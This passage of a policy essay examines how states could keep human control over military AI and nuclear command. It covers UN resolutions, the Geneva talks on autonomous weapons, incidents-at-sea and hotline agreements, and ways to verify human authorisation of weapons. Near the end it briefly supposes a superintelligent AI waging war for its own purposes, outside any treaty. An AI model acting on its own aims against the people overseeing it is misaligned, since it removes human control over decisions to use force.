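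Summits on military AI have produced weaker texts with more supporters. The Seoul document of 2024 repeats the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons, but China did not support the document. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The General Assembly can't compel a state to do either.

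The most recent decision concerns autonomous weapons in general. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva. A Peruvian ambassador had proposed that they start negotiating a treaty and finish a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. After opposition from the United States and Russia, the meeting gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The experts must also work "by consensus", so the same governments can block the next step (Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous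 Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026).

| Text | Who supports it | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | None |
| Leaders' statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Seoul summit document, 2024 | 61 states, without China | Military AI in general, with a passage on nuclear weapons | None |
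| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, with 9 against | AI in nuclear command | Recommendation |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | All 128 members of the convention | Autonomous weapons | A schedule for talks |

### Where the nuclear-armed states stand

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against resolution 80/23: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it. Another 44 states abstained, according to the United Nations. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

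A government can intend to keep a person in control and still not want the UN to ask how. This may explain the American, British and French votes, which seem at odds with those countries' own pledges, quoted in the resolution's preamble alongside China's. The United States gave a similar reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI, which it said could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". It had voted for a similar text a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

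Russia has been more consistent, voting against the resolutions on military AI in both 2024 and 2025. In Geneva, it argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/23 takes note of pledges by the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, but of none by Russia.

China's position is less clear. It joined the 2024 statement but abstained that year on a resolution about autonomous weapons, as did India and Israel, while Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2024). Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, perhaps partly because India can afford more of them.

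The 2026 NPT review conference did not address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) reports that all nine of those states had boycotted the conference.

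### Rules for fighting and rules for starting

Most of these texts cover either nuclear launch or how armed forces use weapons, and leave out the situations in which a machine is most likely to start a war. A Geneva protocol on autonomous weapons would belong to humanitarian law, under which there would be few objections to the drone that mistakenly sank a foreign warship. If the protocol required a person to approve each attack, it would prevent some unauthorised wars as a side effect.

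A few texts come closer to addressing the problem. The 2024 resolution on military AI lists miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, according to the United Nations. Resolution 80/23 mentions the "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons". Neither resolution requires governments to take any measures on vessels such as patrol boats.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union fits the problem better. Each government agreed to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. States could extend the duty to notify to conventional weapons by promising to report at once if an autonomous system has fired without an order. The reporting government would have to admit an embarrassing failure,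 but two hostile governments accepted that prospect in 1971 to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

### Measures for encounters at sea

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes confidence-building measures as steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict. These measures usually involve sharing information, giving notice of activities or allowing some monitoring.

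The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement requires ships to keep well clear of each other and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. The two navies give notice of dangerous exercises and meet every year to review incidents. American officials later credited the agreement with making encounters much safer. It did not settle disputes about where ships could go, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

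The agreement does not seem to cover uncrewed boats or drones, because it defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew, and an aircraft as "manned". It also sets no distance for keeping "well clear", so two navies that program different distances into their vessels may surprise each other. The United States and China have separate rules from 2014, including a voluntary code that 21 navies approved, but the code does not cover coast guards, which do much of the patrolling near disputed reefs.

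Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who have both worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, have proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents to fill this gap. States could also mark uncrewed craft with a particular light or radio signal. A foreign captain who saw the signal would know that the craft might not respond to radio calls and that an odd manoeuvre might be a fault. But the mark would also show that the craft could be sunk without killing anyone. In 2016 a Chinese crew picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days. A more useful mark would therefore show whether the craft is armed and can fire without approval, although navies will not want to reveal that.

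Two more measures come from a group of American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Responding to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl suggests that the two countries notify each other of exercises with autonomous systems. He also wants them to promise that a person will authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, for instance when one ship shadows another. This promise addresses unauthorised war more directly than any of the existing pledges, but it would need an exception for guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

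### One collision, with and without the rules

Suppose the American and Chinese patrol boats from the earlier example approach each other at night. Each travels at 20 knots, or about 10 metres a second, so the gap closes at about 20 metres a second. Then the Chinese boat's rudder jams and it swings towards the American boat.

| Time | Without agreed measures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| The week before | Neither navy knows how the other's boats behave | Both have announced where their uncrewed boats will be and exchanged contact numbers |
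| Rudder jams | The boats are 300 metres apart, 15 seconds from impact | An agreed distance has kept them 1,000 metres apart, 50 seconds from impact |
| Before impact | The American boat detects a ramming attack and fires | The Chinese boat signals that it can't steer, and the American boat turns away with its gun locked |
| Impact | The Chinese boat sinks | The boats scrape and both stay afloat |
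| Five minutes later | Officers in China have a last video image of gunfire | Duty officers on both sides are talking |
| By morning | Both navies have sent warships | Both have sent tugs |
| The next month | Each government publishes its own account | The navies compare recordings |

International collision rules already require a vessel that can't manoeuvre to signal this at night with two red lights, one above the other. The signal works only if the Chinese boat's software detects that the rudder has jammed and the American boat recognises the lights.

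Before the impact, the most important safeguard is the requirement that a person authorise any shot. The extra distance gives the American boat time to turn and its officer time to look, while the contact numbers matter mainly afterwards. If the Chinese navy were ramming on purpose, it could display the same red lights, and the American navy would lose a boat by waiting. That loss is acceptable in peacetime because nobody is on board, but waiting would be much less acceptable if the Chinese boat were heading for a destroyer with 300 people on it.

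The two governments might still refuse. China may not want to announce its patrols near a reef to a country that rejects its claim, or to accept an American announcement if that would seem to permit the patrol. Chinese officials have reportedly compared such measures to giving seat belts to speeding drivers, since they make it safer for the US Navy to operate where China doesn't want it. The objection has some merit, because fear of accidents does discourage some provocative patrols. But neither navy has stopped patrolling out of fear, so both now risk accidents without these protections.

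### Whether anyone answers

The first American-Soviet hotline opened in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline carried text rather than speech, which left less room for misunderstanding. In June 1967, during Israel's war with the Soviet Union's Arab allies, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. American aircraft took off to help, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying towards the fighting.

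The record with China is worse. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and its defence secretary asked for a call, but his Chinese counterpart declined. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung in an empty room a couple of times. China also uses contact as a reward, and in August 2022 it cancelled several military talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed only after the two presidents met in November 2023.

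The closest case to an accident between machines happened in March 2023, when a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea and the drone went down. The two defence ministers spoke the next day, although their countries opposed each other over the war in Ukraine. A day's delay was acceptable because the drone had no weapons ready to retaliate.

A hotline helps only if the country at fault uses it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India did not publicly explain the launch until two days later. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan chose not to retaliate. In May 2025 senior officers used the same hotline to arrange a ceasefire after four days of fighting.

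These cases suggest that officials answer hotlines when their leaders already want to limit a crisis. The cases can't show how many wars hotlines have prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without the hotlines. Officials may also stay silent because they don't yet know what happened or don't have permission to speak. Autonomous weapons would make both problems worse. A duty officer in China would struggle to explain a sinking if the boat's software had produced no explanation, and might need Beijing's approval before admitting that the cause was unknown.

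It would therefore help if the two governments agreed in advance what the first call has to contain. An officer could read out a short statement that a named boat had fired, that nobody had ordered it to, and that the navy had locked the guns on similar boats. Both governments could authorise their officers to say this without first asking permission. The caller could lie, but the other side could soon see whether the remaining boats had stopped firing.

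A newer problem is that people can use language models and voice cloning to impersonate officials, such as an American admiral. Kahl proposes that both governments agree on ways to verify voices and text on official channels, and commit not to fake each other's messages with AI. Even a perfect hotline is too slow to interrupt an exchange of fire that lasts seconds, so it can only stop people from continuing a fight that machines have begun.

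### Why nobody can count human control

Arms control developed around large objects. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites could photograph missile silos, every missile had its own identifying number, and inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in early 2026, as Kimball told an assembly of Nobel laureates.

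Satellite images can't show whether a person controls a weapon. That control consists of what someone in a secure building can know and do before the weapon fires, and new settings can remove it without changing how an armed boat looks. Kahl adds that outsiders can't easily tell which drones or satellites use AI, and that the same software may run on both military and civilian networks. Inspectors who examined the software closely enough to find out might also learn how to hack it.

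Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the same group of experts, says that many systems that officially have a human in the loop reduce that person to a formality. An inspector might find an officer at a console with a working refuse button and still not know whether the officer ever had the time or information to use it.

In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. The pledge was a sincere gesture at a friendly moment, but neither side could check that the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. A nervous leader in a crisis could therefore learn almost nothing from such a pledge about where the other side's missiles were aimed.

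### Partial checks

Some checks would still help. Kahl suggests that the United States and China exchange their principles and procedures for testing their systems, but not the code. An American engineer could then ask whether China had ever tested a boat with a jammed rudder. China might describe tests that it doesn't carry out, but a detailed false account is harder to maintain than a false one-line pledge.

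Inspectors could also look at hardware. If both sides wired an officer's switch into each gun, an inspector could open a panel and see it. Suppose China had 1,000 boats and American inspectors could examine 18 of them at random each year, the number of visits under New START. If a share x of the boats lacked the switch, the chance of finding at least one of them would be about

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁸

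With 50 altered boats, x is 5% and the chance of detection is about 60%. With ten altered boats it falls to 17%, yet ten boats are more than enough to start a war. In the first of the two games between rival governments described earlier, a 17% chance of detection would deter cheating only if the penalty exceeded about six points, which is more than the best outcome was worth. Detection is even less likely if a software update can bypass the switch, because China could install the update the day after the inspectors leave.

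In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed records. Each time a weapon fires, a computer would store the sensor data and the operator's commands, then calculate a hash from them, a short string of characters that comes out completely different if anyone alters the record. A navy, for example, would keep the record secret but hand over the hash. After a disputed sinking, it could release the record for that night alone, and outsiders could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the record.

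This would make an honest explanation after an accident much easier to believe. It would be less useful beforehand. A navy could feed false data into the record from the start, for instance by programming a computer to press the officer's button. Even a genuine record would prove only that a person approved the shot, not that they understood it.

Reaction time is a cruder clue to whether a person approved a shot. If a boat returns fire a tenth of a second after being shot at, no person approved it. But a rival learns this only once the shooting has started, and a boat that waits eight seconds may be programmed to delay.

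### What an unverified pledge is worth

A promise changes a rival's mind only if a government that meant to break it would have been less likely to make it. Suppose American officials think there is a 40% chance that China will really keep people in control. A government that intended to do so would make the pledge 90% of the time, while one that didn't would make it 80% of the time, because it costs nothing. After hearing the pledge, the officials should believe

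P(keeps control | pledge) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 43%

Suppose the pledge comes with inspections, which a cheat would accept only 30% of the time. The probability that a rival who signs will wait then rises to 67%. That is above the 50% needed to make waiting sensible in the stag hunt, while a pledge without inspections leaves it below. The percentages are invented, but the gap between the two results depends mostly on how reluctant a cheat would be to make the promise. Partial checks can therefore be worthwhile even if they would often fail to catch anyone.

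Arms control without inspections has sometimes failed and sometimes worked. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme for years after joining. But in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced, without a treaty or inspections, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and both countries removed a great many. The 1991 pledges probably worked better because both presidents already wanted the weapons gone.

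Pledges can also influence the government that makes them. An American officer who receives a plan for automatic nuclear retaliation can object that it contradicts stated policy, and a contractor may not bother to propose it. These effects don't depend on what China believes, but they do require clear wording, and the existing pledges are weak in this respect. Vaddi asks whether one presidential decision would cover many later strikes timed by autonomous systems. McGuire expects governments to delegate many decisions after the first nuclear use. A pledge about "the decision", in the singular, might allow both.

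### The American and Chinese experts' proposals

The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue focuses on measures that two governments could adopt without trusting each other much. Besides notifications and human authorisation in routine encounters, Kahl proposes shared definitions of dangerous actions and a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command. Sun wants agreed red lines, notice of new deployments and joint crisis simulations.

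The main objection is that these experts have no authority over military forces. Sun thinks that technical arrangements won't hold without political trust, and Xiao Qian, another Chinese participant, considers rebuilding trust the only viable path. If they are right, states may be able to agree on these measures only when relations are good enough that they don't need them. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is some evidence against this, because the US and Soviet navies signed it during the Vietnam War, when the United States was bombing a Soviet ally. Both navies were tired of near misses. Unofficial talks can also prepare a text that officials could use quickly after a frightening accident.

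The two sides also have to decide what to address first. Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of a crisis caused by military AI, so they can't simply start with the biggest risk. Sun suggests starting with technology close to deployment while monitoring the rest. That approach would make armed patrol boats an early priority.

### The Nobel laureates' appeal

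Nobel laureates discussed the subject in July 2026 at an assembly on AI and nuclear war in Castel Gandolfo, Italy. Kimball spoke there and called for immediate action and for firebreaks around nuclear launch and targeting. An appeal from laureates can reach people who have never heard of the Geneva talks, and it doesn't need Russia's agreement.

Such an appeal also has no legal force, and a scientist who has won a prize in chemistry may know little about naval command. Supporters can point to the manifesto that Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and other scientists issued in 1955. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed how to verify arms control, and these contributed to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the test ban had two advantages that human control lacks. Fallout had made the danger visible to ordinary families, and instruments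 could detect a banned explosion from far away. An appeal would be more likely to work if it asked for something outsiders could check, such as a published policy or an inspection of firing switches.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

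The G20 is a reasonable place to seek a compact because it includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India). But the group usually works by consensus, and the United States and Russia have just objected to milder texts at the UN. Britain voted against resolution 80/23, which will make it harder for British officials to press other states on oversight.

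The compact's provisions on incidents could help even though it seems to be about AI in general and governments often exempt their armed forces from general rules. A state that has agreed to disclose serious failures in civilian AI will have people, forms and phone numbers ready to do so. Extending these arrangements to an armed boat would take a political decision but not a new institution. Britain could test how serious its partners are by asking for that extension early, before the wording becomes too vague to argue about.

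### A universal peace treaty

Elias Carayannis and John Draper have proposed a far more ambitious universal peace treaty, in which states would formally commit themselves to peace and to ending their existing wars, together with a convention on cyberweapons and AI. They worry about an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, emerging while states still regard war as normal. A government might use the AI to dominate the world, or the AI might go to war for its own purposes.

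States renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, but most of them were fighting within 15 years. The UN Charter already forbids aggression, and governments that break it usually claim self-defence, as they could under a new treaty. Defenders of the pact reply that it mattered despite the violations, because it helped to make conquest illegal, so that states could no longer gain lawful title to land just by seizing it.

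The proposal has a more specific weakness against unauthorised war, because a peace treaty restrains people who are deciding whether to fight, and nobody decides to start an unauthorised war. The American and Chinese governments could both ratify the treaty in good faith, and a boat with a misprogrammed gun would still open fire. An AI system with its own aims would not be a party to the treaty. Carayannis and Draper could rightly answer that two countries with a real peace between them would keep fewer armed boats at the reef and would be quicker to believe that a sinking was an accident. That would probably save more lives than any hotline. But the countries most likely to achieve such a peace are also the least likely to need protection from each other's machines.
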